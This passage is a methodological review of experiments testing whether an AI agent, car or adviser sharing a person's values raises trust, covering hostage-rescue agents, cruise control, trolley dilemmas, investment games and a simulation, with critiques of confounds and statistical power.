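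Participants' choices of agent, however, suggest that many did distinguish between the agents, and that the agent they found most similar was often the one they trusted most. More than 72% chose an agent that they had ranked highest on similarity and trust. Even if that figure applies to each scale separately, at least 44% must have chosen an agent that came top on both. If similarity and trust were unrelated within each person, the same agent would come top on both scales for only about a fifth of participants, apart from ties. Ties weaken this evidence, because Anna has five agents in joint first place and whichever one she chooses could count as her highest-ranked.

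Pooling also makes the result look more precise than it is. Standard significance tests treat the 436 sheets as if each came from a different person. But Anna's five sheets are identical, so the other four add almost nothing to the first. Even with only 89 independent sheets, a correlation of 0.46 would be more than six standard errors from zero, so correcting for this matters little for whether a correlation exists. Interpreting the correlation is a more serious problem.

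A researcher could remove the general tendencies by subtracting each participant's average from their ratings. The analysis would then test whether a participant trusts an agent more than her average when she finds it more similar than her average. Anna's and Ben's ratings would all become zero. A multilevel model serves the same purpose by estimating each participant's general rating level separately.

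This would still not show that perceived similarity causes trust, since trust may come first. Something else about an agent may also raise both ratings. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions (2026)*, making an AI more competent led people to trust it more and to see it as more similar to themselves, although the gain in similarity levelled off after a medium degree of competence. That experiment measured general similarity, not similarity of values, but answers to a question such as whether an agent "thinks like you" may well reflect both. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the correlation could come from people judging the suggestions and scenarios consistently.

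### Comparing trust across the agents as assigned

The original design allows a better test, which the paper does not report. The test would subtract each participant's trust rating for G5 from their rating for G1, then average the differences over all participants. Anna's difference is 4 − 4 and Ben's is 2 − 2, so both are zero, and the test correctly finds no effect. It also rules out the possibility that trusting an agent made it seem similar, because the researchers fixed each agent's values before the participant read its advice. With 89 participants, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

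The wording of the agents' statements could still have affected the results, because each participant's profile determined which values each agent expressed, and only the order of appearance was random. If most participants ranked self-direction near the top, a low average for G1 might mean only that people dislike being told that a dangerous decision is up to them. The researchers could address this by comparing how people who rank a value high and people who rank it low react to the same sentence expressing it.

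The failed manipulation check makes a finding of no difference in trust between G1 and G5 harder to interpret. Shared values might have no effect on trust, or participants might not have noticed the values in the messages. If participants trusted G1 more than G5, this would still be evidence that matching an agent to someone's questionnaire profile raises trust, even if participants could not say which agent was most like them.

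Other researchers may be able to run the comparison, because Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) have made the raw data and an R data file public in *Data underlying the publication*. The analysis requires knowing which participant and which agent each rating belongs to, but the dataset's description does not specify whether the files include those labels. The original researchers must have had the agent labels at some point, since the paper includes a chart of similarity ratings for each of the five agents.

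### What the authors conclude

Mehrotra and colleagues describe their hypothesis, that value similarity increases trust, as partially accepted. They report "an overall significant effect" of value similarity on trust and maintain that the failed manipulation did not interfere with the paper's main goal. Their conference poster presents the positive effect without mentioning the failed manipulation. Mehrotra's thesis reprints the study, including the failed check, but lists among its main lessons that value similarity "positively affects the human trust in the AI agent".

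People who rated an agent as more similar to themselves also tended to rate it as more trustworthy, as one would expect if shared values increase trust. Participants' choices and explanations make it unlikely that this pattern arose only because some people give higher ratings in general. But the data do not show that the agents' values caused the trust.

The paper also encourages designers to build agents that express human values, on the grounds that people will trust an agent more if its values are similar to their own. But designers cannot directly choose how similar an agent seems to the person reading what it says. A designer who used the paper's method to build the closest possible match would produce G1, which participants found less similar to themselves than G2 or G3.

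## Scenario experiments with cars and medical AI that decide as the participant would

Participants in the hostage experiment had to infer each agent's values from the wording of its advice. Psychologists in the Netherlands and Japan made it much easier to notice whether a machine shared the participant's values. Their participants said what they wanted a machine to do, such as whether a car with failed brakes should swerve away from five pedestrians and hit one instead. They then read about a machine that did what they had chosen, or the opposite, and rated how much they trusted it.

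Researchers randomly assign whether each participant's machine decides as the participant would, which addresses the objection that prior attitudes could explain survey results. However, all the losses are imagined, and the experiments measure only subjective trust.

Researchers can match the AI's decision to the participant's only by asking participants first what they would decide, but asking may exaggerate the effect. Someone who has just said that the car should save the five people, and then reads that it ran them over, has a fresh opinion to defend. A car owner who had never thought about the question might care much less.

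### Cruise control with the driver's own priorities

In 2012, Verberne, Ham and Midden of Eindhoven University of Technology published *Trust in smart systems*, an experiment on adaptive cruise control, which accelerates and brakes for the driver. Participants ranked four driving goals: energy efficiency, speed, comfort and safety. They then read about a system with the same ranking or the reverse, and they trusted the system more when its ranking matched theirs.

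The reversal created a problem because someone who put safety first and got a mismatched system read about a car that put safety last. If many participants ranked safety highly, most of the mismatched systems would have seemed dangerous, and people might distrust a dangerous car whatever their own priorities.

The researchers noticed this and repeated the experiment without the safety goal. In *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads*, by Verberne, Ham and Midden, 61 participants ranked comfort, energy efficiency and speed, then read about three cruise control systems. One only told the driver when and how hard to brake or accelerate, another braked and accelerated itself while giving the driver this information, and the third did so without informing the driver. Each description showed the system's ranking beside the participant's own, so participants could see whether they matched.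 For each participant, either all three systems had the same ranking as the participant or all three had the reverse.

| Rating | Shared goals | Reversed goals | Variation that sharing goals accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 4.40 | 3.95 | 6% |
| Acceptability (−2 to 2) | 0.58 | −0.10 | 12% |

The difference in trustworthiness is a little under half a standard deviation, which would be a respectable effect if it were certain. It is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which ignores the possibility that shared goals reduce trust. A two-tailed test gives a p-value of about 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.93 points. The one-tailed test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction from their first experiment, but the result would be weak evidence on its own.

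The effect on acceptability is clearer and less surprising. A driver who wants to save fuel has an obvious reason to want a cruise control system that saves fuel. Trust is similar, because it depends partly on expecting the system to serve one's goals. A participant who reads that the system has exactly her goals already has much of what she needs to form that expectation, though she still has to decide whether the system will work.

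Participants may still have considered safety after it was dropped from the list. The researchers described comfort as relaxed driving without sudden braking or accelerating, and speed as arriving in the least time. If most participants ranked comfort above speed, most mismatched systems ranked speed above comfort, which sounds more dangerous. The paper compares everyone with shared goals to everyone with reversed goals and does not report how participants ranked the goals, so this explanation remains possible.

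### Treatment policies and failed brakes

Ryosuke Yokoi and Kazuya Nakayachi, psychologists at Doshisha University, tested the same idea in medicine in *The effects of shared policy of medical treatment on trust in artificial intelligence* (2018). They asked participants to imagine a medical situation and varied whether the decision-maker was an AI or a human and whether it shared the participant's treatment policy. In the first study, with 165 participants, a shared policy raised trust in both the AI and the human, though participants trusted the AI less overall. A second study, with 139 participants and better manipulation-check questions, mostly reproduced these results.

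Their next experiments used versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Diverting it is the utilitarian choice because it produces the greater good. Leaving it alone is the deontological choice, on the principle that one must not deliberately harm somebody even to save others. Yokoi explains in the doctoral thesis *自動運転車に対する信頼の規定因の検討* (roughly, "What determines trust in self-driving cars") that such a choice should count as a shared value because a decision about whom to protect is a goal, and shared goals are part of Earle and Cvetkovich's model.

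Yokoi and Nakayachi reported three of these experiments in *Trust in Autonomous Cars* (*Human Factors*, 2021) and two more in *The Effect of Value Similarity on Trust in the Automation Systems* (*International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction*, 2021). In each, participants made the choice themselves, read about a machine or a human who made the same choice or the other one, and answered questions about trust.

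| Experiment | The choice | What most participants preferred | Did a matching decision raise trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Factors* 1: 128 students | Hit five people, or swerve and hit one | Saving the five (about 80%) | Yes, for a shared utilitarian choice |
| *Human Factors* 2: 71 students | Hit five people, or swerve and hit a woman and a baby | Saving the woman and baby (about 80%) | No effect detected |
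| *Human Factors* 3: 196 students | The same | Saving the woman and baby (about 60%) | No effect detected |
| *Human-Computer Interaction* 1: 270 students | Hit two people, or swerve and hit one | Saving the two (about 70%) | Yes, for both choices |
| *Human-Computer Interaction* 2: 605 graduates | Treat one patient already in hospital, or two who arrive later | Treating the one (about 80%) | Yes, for both choices |

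The labels "utilitarian" and "deontological" fit some of these choices better than others. A student who wants the car to spare the woman and baby may think it wrong to swerve into anyone, or may care more about babies. A graduate who wants the hospital to treat the patient already there may believe that patients should wait their turn. The experiments show that the machine made the same decision as the participant would, but not whether participants thought it shared their principles.

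In the car experiments, the people in danger were pedestrians, so participants were not vulnerable in the ordinary sense. Yokoi adopts Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust and treats it as willingness to let the car drive despite possible harm. The experiments therefore tested whether a car's treatment of strangers made participants more willing to let it drive.

### Why two experiments found no effect

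The *Human Factors* paper concludes that the effect of sharing moral beliefs depends on which beliefs people and cars share. Its results support this only weakly, because an effect can be the same size in two experiments and reach statistical significance in only one, especially when samples are small.

Suppose a matching decision raises trust by 0.3 standard deviations, somewhat less than the difference in the cruise control experiment. An experiment that splits 71 people into two equal groups would detect this effect only about 24% of the time. With 196 people the chance is about 56%, so there is about a one in three chance that both experiments would miss it. An effect of shared deontological choices would be even harder to detect, because only around 57 of the 71 students and 118 of the 196 preferred the deontological option, and some of those read about a human driver.

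The scenario could also explain this result. A car that swerves to save five people visibly acts to help them, but if it drives straight on and spares a woman and a baby, participants might think it simply failed to react. They would then have no reason to feel that it shares their values.

Yokoi and Nakayachi tested this in a third 2021 paper, *Trust in autonomous cars: The role of value similarity and capacity for sympathy*, published in the *Japanese Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. Their online experiment had 609 graduates as participants. According to Yokoi's *2021 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, it used the same choice between five pedestrians and a woman with a baby. This time, participants trusted the car more when its choice matched theirs, whether that choice was utilitarian or deontological.

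The scenario alone therefore cannot explain the earlier null results. An experiment with 609 people would detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations about 96% of the time, so sample size is the simplest explanation. But the populations also differed, and graduates from the general public may react differently from students. Yokoi's thesis still allows that the effect of a shared deontological choice may vary with the scenario. This caution is reasonable, but two small experiments whose results a larger one did not reproduce are weak evidence for it.

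Sample size also limits what we can conclude about how large these effects are. Yokoi's thesis summary gives only their direction, and the abstract of the *Human Factors* paper says only that a shared utilitarian belief "strongly influenced" trust. An experiment with 128 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, while one with 605 or 609 has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations. The later experiments could therefore have detected effects too small to matter much to a car manufacturer.

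### When most participants want the same decision

Random assignment ensures that matched and mismatched participants are similar people, but the cars they read about can still differ. If most people want the car to save five people, most matched participants read about a car that saves them and most mismatched participants read about one that kills them. The two groups might then differ in trust because of what the car did, rather than because of whether it decided as they would.

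To see how large this problem can be, suppose that 80% of participants want to save the five. Suppose also that everybody, whatever they want, gives a trust rating of 4 to a car that saves the five and 3 to a car that spares the one, so matching has no effect on trust.

| | Car saves the five | Car spares the one |
|---|---|---|
| Participant wants to save the five | 4 (match) | 3 (mismatch) |
| Participant wants to spare the one | 4 (mismatch) | 3 (match) |

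In the matched group, 80% of participants read about a car that saves the five, so the average rating is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3, or 3.8. In the mismatched group only 20% do, and the average is 3.2. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that matching raises trust by 0.6 points, even though it has no effect. The false effect shrinks to 0.4 points if 70% of participants prefer saving the five, to 0.2 if 60% do, and to zero if opinion is evenly divided.

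Researchers can solve this by comparing matched with mismatched participants separately for each preference, then averaging the two differences with equal weight. In the example, a match seems to add a point among people who want to save the five and subtract a point among people who want to spare the one, so the average is zero, which is correct. In general, if matching adds *m* points and saving the five adds *d* points, the difference is *m* + *d* among people who want to save the five and *m* − *d* among people who want to spare the one, and the average is *m*.

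The *Human Factors* results do not pass this test. If *m* and *d* were equal, a shared utilitarian choice would raise trust by 2*m* and a shared deontological choice would not raise it, which is the pattern the three experiments seemed to show. The first experiment could hardly have settled the matter alone, since only about 26 of its 128 students preferred the deontological choice, leaving around 13 with a matching decision and 13 without.

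In the two later papers, matching raised trust whichever decision participants preferred. This requires both *m* + *d* and *m* − *d* to be positive, so the effect of matching must be larger than any effect of the decision itself. This result is the best evidence in the series that agreement matters. However, the estimate for the less popular choice is always the less certain of the two. In the triage experiment, it depends on about 120 of the 605 participants, some of whom read about a human doctor.

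The other experiments guard against this flaw less well. The 2018 comparison of shared and unshared treatment policies could have it too if most participants favoured the same policy. The cruise control follow-up removed the most worrying difference between the systems by dropping safety from the goals, but it did not separate participants by their rankings. Three goals can be ranked in six ways, so dividing the 61 participants would have left only about five people for each ranking in each condition.

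*Understanding Passenger Acceptance of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) provides some direct evidence on whether a car's decision affects trust by itself. Participants imagined being the passenger. When the choice was between the passenger and one pedestrian, they trusted a car that protected the passenger more than one that protected the pedestrian or chose at random. When several pedestrians were at risk, they showed no preference in most conditions. A car's decision can therefore clearly affect trust when the person rating it would be the victim, but the effect may be small in dilemmas about numbers of lives, which are closer to Yokoi and Nakayachi's.

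### A car that differs from its passenger

An experiment in *Research on the influence and mechanism of human–vehicle moral matching on trust* (Chen, Zu and Song, 2023) suggests the opposite. The researchers assigned the car's decision directly. They used a questionnaire to select 200 people in China who scored high on utilitarian morality and low on deontological morality, or the reverse, and compared the two groups. Each participant watched a video of a car that either changed course to hit one person instead of five or stayed on course and hit the five. Average trust on a five-point scale was as follows.

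| | Utilitarian car | Deontological car |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian participants | 3.36 | 3.80 |
| Deontological participants | 3.08 | 2.99 |

Trust was highest when a utilitarian person had a deontological car. Averaged over both types of people, as above, a match reduced trust by about 0.27 points, roughly two standard errors. Chen and colleagues attribute this to self-interest, suggesting that people who weigh consequences may prefer a partner who sticks to rules, much as a hard bargainer might prefer to deal with someone honest.

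That would mean similarity is sometimes the wrong thing to look for in an agent, but the paper's reporting is inconsistent. The text lists 107 deontological and 93 utilitarian participants, while the groups in the table add up to 94 and 106. According to one sentence in the results, trust was also highest among utilitarian participants with a utilitarian car, which contradicts the averages and the paper's own conclusion.

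The match is also of a different kind, because Chen and colleagues classified people by their agreement with general statements, such as that it is wrong to violate society's unwritten rules, and not by what they thought the car should do. They confirmed the classification by asking whether each person would report a friend's mistake to win a promotion. A person who would never betray a friend may well want a car to hit one pedestrian instead of five, and would then disagree with the "matching" car. Mehrotra and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they used participants' general values to write advice for a hostage rescue.

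### Agreement, competence and sympathy

A participant may firmly believe that a car should save the five. If she reads that it killed them, she learns that its priorities differ from hers, but she may also conclude that it made a mistake. Her trust could then fall for the same reason it would if the car misjudged a bend. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the experiment may have changed how she sees the car's ability as well as its integrity. Twyman and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their advisers opinions unrelated to the estimates, but it is much harder to avoid when the decision itself shows the agent's values.

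Comparisons with humans show that people look for more than agreement. In the *Human Factors* experiments, participants who preferred the deontological option trusted the car less than a human driver even when the car did what they wanted. Yokoi's *2020 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* describes the same comparison for the next two experiments. The 270 students, most of whom wanted to save two pedestrians instead of one, trusted the car about as much as a human driver. But the 605 graduates, most of whom wanted to treat the patient already in hospital, trusted the medical AI less than a human doctor.

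Yokoi suspected that people who make deontological choices do so partly out of sympathy for the victims, and that they want the decision-maker to share that sympathy. So Yokoi also asked participants in the experiment with 609 graduates how far the car or the human driver could sympathise with the pedestrians. They thought the car could not, and a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, indicated that this belief lowered their trust in it. A related study, *Artificial Intelligence Is Trusted Less than a Doctor in Medical Treatment Decisions* (2020), examined perceived care and value similarity and also found lower trust in the AI.

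The explanation is plausible, and it fits Mayer and colleagues' account of trustworthiness, which includes benevolence. A car can make the same decision as the participant without caring about anyone. But the researchers did not vary sympathy, so people who were already uneasy about the car may have rated it lower on both sympathy and trust. A better test would describe the same car to some participants as designed to weigh the victims' suffering and to others as designed to count deaths.

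### Why manufacturers may find the effect hard to use

Yokoi doubts that manufacturers could raise trust by matching a car's moral decisions to its user's, because people's preferences change with the scenario. A manufacturer who asked customers about one dilemma would therefore learn little about what they wanted in another. The decisions of a car that always saved the larger number would match the choices of about 80% of the students in the first *Human Factors* experiment, but only about 20% in the second and 40% in the third, where the smaller number included a baby.

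Yokoi also cautions that none of the experiments compares moral agreement with safety or driving accuracy, which earlier research on trust in self-driving cars had focused on. A buyer who learns that a car would decide the trolley problem as she would, but crashes twice as often as its rival, may well ignore the moral agreement. Researchers could test this by varying both, as Twyman and colleagues did with human advisers.

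In the cruise control follow-up, participants gave an average trustworthiness rating of 4.78 to the system that only provided information, 4.10 to the one that took over and explained itself, and 3.65 to the one that took over in silence. The 1.13-point gap between the highest and lowest ratings is two and a half times the 0.45 points that shared goals added. Each participant saw all three systems but only one kind of ranking, which probably made the differences between systems stand out more. Even so, participants seem to have cared at least as much about how much control the system took and whether it told them what it was doing as about whether it shared their goals.

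## Games with money and driving simulators that measure trust by what people do

The participants who read about cars and medical AI only reported how much they trusted them. Other researchers asked people to stake money on an AI agent or let it make decisions that affected their pay. In the two main experiments of this kind, people rated an agent that resembled them more highly but did not stake noticeably more on it. However, both experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect on behaviour, and one changed the agent's face along with its goals.

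### What a stake measures

A participant may rate an agent highly on a questionnaire out of politeness, since she risks nothing by doing so, but if she stakes something on the agent, she can lose it when the agent lets her down. In *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022) gave each participant $50 and paired them with either a person or a small robot. In each of five rounds, the participant lent the partner between $1 and $13. The partner used the loan to collect valuable boxes in a virtual maze, then chose how much to pay back. Participants kept whatever money they had at the end, so a larger loan put more of it at risk.

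In the third and fourth rounds, the partner disappointed the participant by running badly, by collecting boxes that paid only the partner, or by paying back less than promised for no visible reason. The participant got the same amount back in every case. Running badly lowered ratings of the partner's ability the most, but the type of failure had no detectable effect on later loans. Perhaps people who stake money care more about how much comes back than about why. But the experiment had only 44 participants, about seven for each combination of partner and failure, so it could have missed even a large difference.

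How much money people stake on an agent, and whether they hand over control to it, also depend on things other than trust. In *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025), participants delegated too little to both an AI agent and a human one, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did. The researchers suggest that people refuse to delegate mainly because they like making their own decisions. People may also delegate to have someone else to blame, a motive that Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026) cite from earlier research on investors in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*.

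The amounts also vary widely from person to person. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), participants chose how much of an imaginary sum to give a financial adviser to invest. About 6% gave nothing, while about 11% gave €100,000. The average did not rise when the AI adviser had been through stricter quality checks. When people differ this much, researchers need a large sample to detect the effect of any feature of the agent, including its values.

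### An adviser that prefers the same size of investment

Yokoi and Nakayachi's *Study on effect of shared investing strategy on trust in AI* measured both kinds of trust in one experiment. The researchers tested 101 students in Japan and excluded one for careless answers. Each student first said whether they preferred large or small investments, then played ten rounds of a computer game, starting with 50 points.

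In every round, the student read about a company starting a new business and pressed a button to see what an AI adviser recommended. They then invested either 10 points or 1. If the business succeeded, investing 10 points earned 20 and investing 1 earned 2. If it failed, the student lost the points they had invested. The researchers defined a good decision as investing 10 points in a business that succeeded or 1 point in a business that failed. After each round, students learned how the business had done, whether the AI's advice had matched their preferred strategy and whether the advice had been good.

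Everyone received a ¥500 gift card, and the students knew that an additional cash payment depended on their results. They could miss out on that payment but could not lose any of their own money.

The researchers randomly assigned each student either an AI that usually recommended the student's preferred strategy or one that usually recommended the other strategy. Both gave good advice six times out of ten. In a trial run with seven good recommendations, trust was so high in both groups that a difference between them would have been hard to detect.

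| Rounds out of ten | Shared strategy | Unshared strategy |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends the student's preferred strategy | 8 (5 good) | 2 (1 good) |
| AI recommends the other strategy | 2 (1 good) | 8 (5 good) |
| AI's advice is good | 6 | 6 |
| Student's preferred strategy is good | 6 | 4 |

After the tenth round, the students learned that there would be 15 more investments and chose how many of them to leave to the AI. This number, from 0 to 15, was the measure of behavioural trust. They then filled in a questionnaire, which gave these averages on five-point scales:

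| Measure | Shared strategy | Unshared strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived value similarity | 3.01 | 2.29 |
| Trust | 3.27 | 2.85 |
| Perceived ability | 3.10 | 2.74 |
| Perceived integrity | 3.48 | 3.16 |
| Investments left to the AI (of 15) | 8.96 | 8.69 |

Students rated the AI that shared their strategy as more similar to themselves, so the manipulation check succeeded, but their average similarity rating was only at the midpoint of the scale. Yokoi and Nakayachi concluded that a shared strategy had no significant effect on either kind of trust. Students who thought the AI was more able trusted it more on both measures.

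### How firm the null results are

The conclusion about questionnaire trust depends on a statistical adjustment. The gap between 3.27 and 2.85 is about 0.58 standard deviations, and a simple comparison of the two averages gives a p-value of about 0.005, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers instead adjusted for how able and honest the students thought the AI was, which raised the p-value to 0.056.

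This adjustment may have removed part of the effect of sharing a strategy. Both AIs were right equally often, yet students thought the one with their own strategy was more able. If sharing a strategy makes an adviser seem more skilled, and people trust advisers who seem skilled, then adjusting for perceived ability hides some of the trust that sharing produces. Adjusting for integrity is riskier still, because perceived integrity is one of the main ways shared values could produce trust. The ratings therefore suggest that the match did raise subjective trust, at least partly by making the AI look competent.

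The adjustment makes no difference to the handovers, because the two groups' averages were almost the same. Students with the matching AI handed over 0.27 more investments on average, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 fewer to 1.9 more. An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.56 standard deviations, which here is about 2.3 of the 15 investments. The result is therefore good evidence against a large effect on behaviour but weak evidence against a small one. If a match added 0.3 standard deviations, or a little over one investment, the experiment would have detected it only about a third of the time.

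The game may also have hidden a greater willingness to rely on a matching AI. Each round had exactly one good option, so giving both AIs the same accuracy meant that students' own strategies could not do equally well in both groups. Students with the matching AI saw their preferred strategy turn out right in six rounds, as often as the AI's advice. Those with the other AI saw theirs turn out right in only four, which gave them a practical reason to hand over decisions and could have offset the effect of matching. Better luck may also have put the group with the matching AI in a good mood and raised their trust ratings.

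The link between perceived ability and handovers is less certain than the paper's p-value of below 0.001 implies. Students who rated the AI one point higher on ability left about one more investment to it. The paper's model treats the 15 investments as independent decisions, but each student gave a single number, and those numbers varied more than twice as much as the model assumes. Allowing for this would roughly double the margin of error and raise the p-value to around 0.09. The link between perceived ability and questionnaire trust is stronger, but each student gave both ratings in the same sitting.

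### Shared goals and shared means

Yokoi and Nakayachi suggest that sharing a strategy mattered little because a strategy is only a means to a goal. The students' main goal was to earn points, and even an AI with the opposite strategy served it. They note that sharing driving goals had a large effect in the first cruise control experiment, while sharing a medical policy, which is a means of curing a disease, had a small one. They advise developers to make an investment AI recommend whatever earns the most, regardless of the strategy its user prefers.

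The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the experiments they compare differ in much more than whether people shared goals or means. The choice between 10 points and 1 is also probably not purely a question of means. A student who always invests 1 point may accept lower earnings to avoid losing 10 because avoiding losses is itself one of her goals.

A 2020 survey experiment, *The effect of the difference between shared goals and means on trust*, tested the idea with 218 participants. The informant was either an AI or a human, and shared either the participant's goals or means. Sharing goals was better for trust when the informant was human, but sharing means was better when it was an AI. This is the opposite of what Yokoi and Nakayachi's explanation predicts for AI. People may not think of an AI as having its own goals, and so may see similarity to themselves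 only in its methods.

The survey is inconclusive because each of its four groups had only about 55 people, and participants did not stake money on the informant. It also compared two kinds of sharing only with each other, so it did not measure how much either one adds to trust compared with sharing nothing.

### A virtual driver called Bob

Verberne, Ham and Midden, who had run the cruise control experiments, went on to give the car a driver. Their experiment, *Trusting a virtual driver that looks, acts, and thinks like you* (2015), put 111 people in a driving simulator with a virtual agent. The Association for Psychological Science's *Similarity to Human Drivers Inspires Trust in Self-Driving Cars* describes the procedure. The agent's name was Bob, and for half of the participants he resembled them in three ways:

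- His face was an equal blend of the participant's own face and a standard male one.
- His head movements matched the participant's.
- He had the participant's driving goals, such as comfort or speed.

The other participants met a Bob without these adjustments. Everyone played an investment game in which they chose how many credits to give him. The game tripled those credits, and Bob decided how many to return. If a participant gave him 4 credits, he received 12, and the participant gained if he returned more than 4. Participants also planned routes with Bob's help and let him drive in the simulator, then said whether they trusted him to take over the driving.

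People with the similar Bob gave him no more credits than the others did, but they said they trusted him more as a driver, and they were less worried about their physical safety. They trusted him more both before and after a short drive with him.

The salient value similarity model may explain the difference between the measures. Bob's preference for comfort over speed affects how he drives but not whether he returns credits. The type of measure may also matter, because giving credits is an action and saying that one trusts a driver is not. Bob's task and the type of measure changed together, so the experiment cannot show which caused the difference. It also had only an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.53 standard deviations, so a small effect on the credits remains possible.

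### Why three changes at once cannot isolate values

Only one of Bob's three similarities, driving goals, concerned values, and the other two may have been enough to raise trust. In an earlier experiment by Verberne and colleagues, a virtual agent copied participants' head movements after a delay of several seconds. For each of ten routes, participants could take the safe option of planning it themselves or take a risk and let the agent plan it. They gave more routes to an agent that copied them than to one that replayed the previous participant's movements. Mimicry clearly changed behavioural trust, even though it gave participants no information about the agent's values.

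A mediation analysis indicated that participants trusted the similar Bob more because they perceived him as similar. But they could have found him similar because of his face alone, so the analysis supports a link between trust and similarity in general and cannot isolate the role of values.

The researchers could have varied the three features independently by using eight versions of Bob, each with about 14 of the 111 participants. They could still have measured the effect of driving goals by comparing everyone whose goals Bob shared with everyone whose goals he did not, or about 55 people with 56. The two groups would have had the same mix of faces and head movements. But goals alone probably have a smaller effect than all three features together, so detecting that effect would take more people.

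### Advisers that share the client's attitude to risk

Financial advice is a good setting for experiments on shared values, because people differ in how much risk they want and researchers can measure it. Suppose a client prefers a guaranteed £40 to an even chance of £100 or nothing. She gives up £10 on average for safety, and an adviser who shares her attitude to risk would also recommend the £40.

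Lambrecht and colleagues recruited 1,000 people in the UK for a ten-week investment experiment. They told some participants that an algorithm matched to their attitude to risk would advise them, and others that such an algorithm would invest for them unless they overruled it. A control group heard nothing about an algorithm. The researchers then measured everyone's attitude to risk. In every group, almost 80% of those invited joined the investment market, so the promise of a matched algorithm did not noticeably increase participation.

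The experiment also shows that handing over control can be a misleading measure of trust. By the last week, about 25% of the people who only received advice had moved all their money into cash, compared with only 0.4% of those whose algorithm invested by default. The recommendations suited both groups equally well, so the researchers attribute much of the difference to inertia. Leaving an algorithm in charge takes no effort, so participants may do it without particularly trusting it. Yokoi and Nakayachi avoided this problem by making students choose a number.

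An experiment by economists including Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt and Chris Starmer comes closer to testing whether people want an algorithm with their own preferences. *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary from the Swiss economics institute TWI, reports that most participants were happy to let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them if it always picked the one with the highest average payout. Noticeably fewer would let an algorithm choose if it used their past choices to predict what they would pick themselves. In the example above, the first algorithm would take the gamble, which is worth £50 on average, and the second would take the certain £40 that the client prefers.

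The researchers ruled out dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices as a main cause. People may regard their own caution as a weakness and want an adviser without it. They may also see little point in delegating to a copy of themselves, or may find "the highest average" easier to understand than a method based on "modern decision science". When a lottery paid nothing, participants became more likely to abandon the algorithm that imitated them, but not the one that maximised the average. This suggests that similarity did not make participants more willing to stay with an algorithm after a bad result.

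People may also be unable to tell which agent is closest to them. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and write instructions for an AI agent. The researchers built one agent from each person's choices and another from their instructions. Participants then picked one of the two to make new choices that could determine their bonus. They mostly picked the agent they believed would match them better, but they identified the better match no more often than chance.

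This result is less surprising given that the agents predicted 74% and 71% of people's later choices on average, a difference of less than half a question in 13, and that participants had not seen either agent at work. Still, it shows that people can choose which agent to delegate to based on a perceived match, even when that perception has little to do with the actual match.

People also tend to assume that an AI is like them before they know anything about it. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, paid participants for correctly predicting what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in problems about risk, patience and generosity. Participants' predictions leaned towards their own choices. In the researchers' model, a person's prediction is

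ρ × (own choice) + (1 − ρ) × (average human choice) + r × (the AI's difference from that average).

Here ρ measures how much people project their own preferences onto the AI, and r measures how much they recognise that it differs from humans in general. Someone who sees the AI accurately has a ρ of 0 and an r of 1.

Suppose a woman would put 80% of her savings into shares, the average person would put in 50%, and the AI would put in 30%. If ρ and r are both 0.5, she expects the AI to choose 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−20), or 55%. She therefore thinks the AI's choice is 25 points from hers, when the gap is really 50. An experimenter who compares an adviser whose preferences match the participant's with one whose preferences are unstated may find little difference in trust, because participants already assume the second adviser is partly like them.

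Real AI advisers may not match their clients closely. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* describes a study in which human and AI advisers chose portfolios for the same ten fictional clients. Most of the AI systems favoured cautious portfolios and adjusted less to differences between clients than the humans did, though some newer models recommended more risk than the humans. The human advisers tended to project their own investment preferences onto the clients.

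None of these experiments randomly gave some people an adviser with their own attitude to risk and others an adviser with somebody else's. Schleef (2026) uses a measure that would suit such a test. Participants choose from lists of lotteries that an algorithm has selected and ordered to serve either their own preferences or the platform's objective. After ten rounds with each algorithm, they can pay to change the probability of facing one or the other in the last ten rounds. The price they offer can reveal a slight preference that a yes-or-no choice about handing over control would miss. If a researcher replaced the platform's algorithm with one tuned to a different participant, the price would measure how much people value the match.

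## Computer models of trust between a person and a robot with different priorities

Most of the experiments with money and driving simulators were too small to detect a moderate effect of shared values on behaviour. Computer simulations avoid this problem because researchers can run any number of missions and choose the priorities of both the person and the robot. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a long series of risky decisions to see how a mismatch in priorities affects trust. The mismatch lowered trust mainly when danger was common, and trust also fell in some pairs whose priorities matched perfectly. However, the researchers wrote the rules that the simulated person follows, and one of these rules already ties trust to shared priorities. The simulation can therefore show the consequences of the rules, but it can't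 test whether real people behave this way.

### The mission and the two sets of priorities

In the simulation, a person searches a town for threats, one site at a time. A drone scans each site, and a robot then recommends either sending in an armoured vehicle or going straight in. The vehicle protects the person from any threat but takes time to deploy. The person makes the final decision.

The person and the robot score each outcome with the same formula:

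*R* = −*w* × *h* − (1 − *w*) × *c*

- *R* is the reward. It is never above zero, so the best outcome is the one closest to zero.
- *h* is harm, which is 10 if the person meets a threat without the vehicle and 0 otherwise.
- *c* is delay, which is 10 if the person uses the vehicle and 0 otherwise.
- *w* is the safety weight, between 0 and 1, and 1 − *w* is the weight on time.

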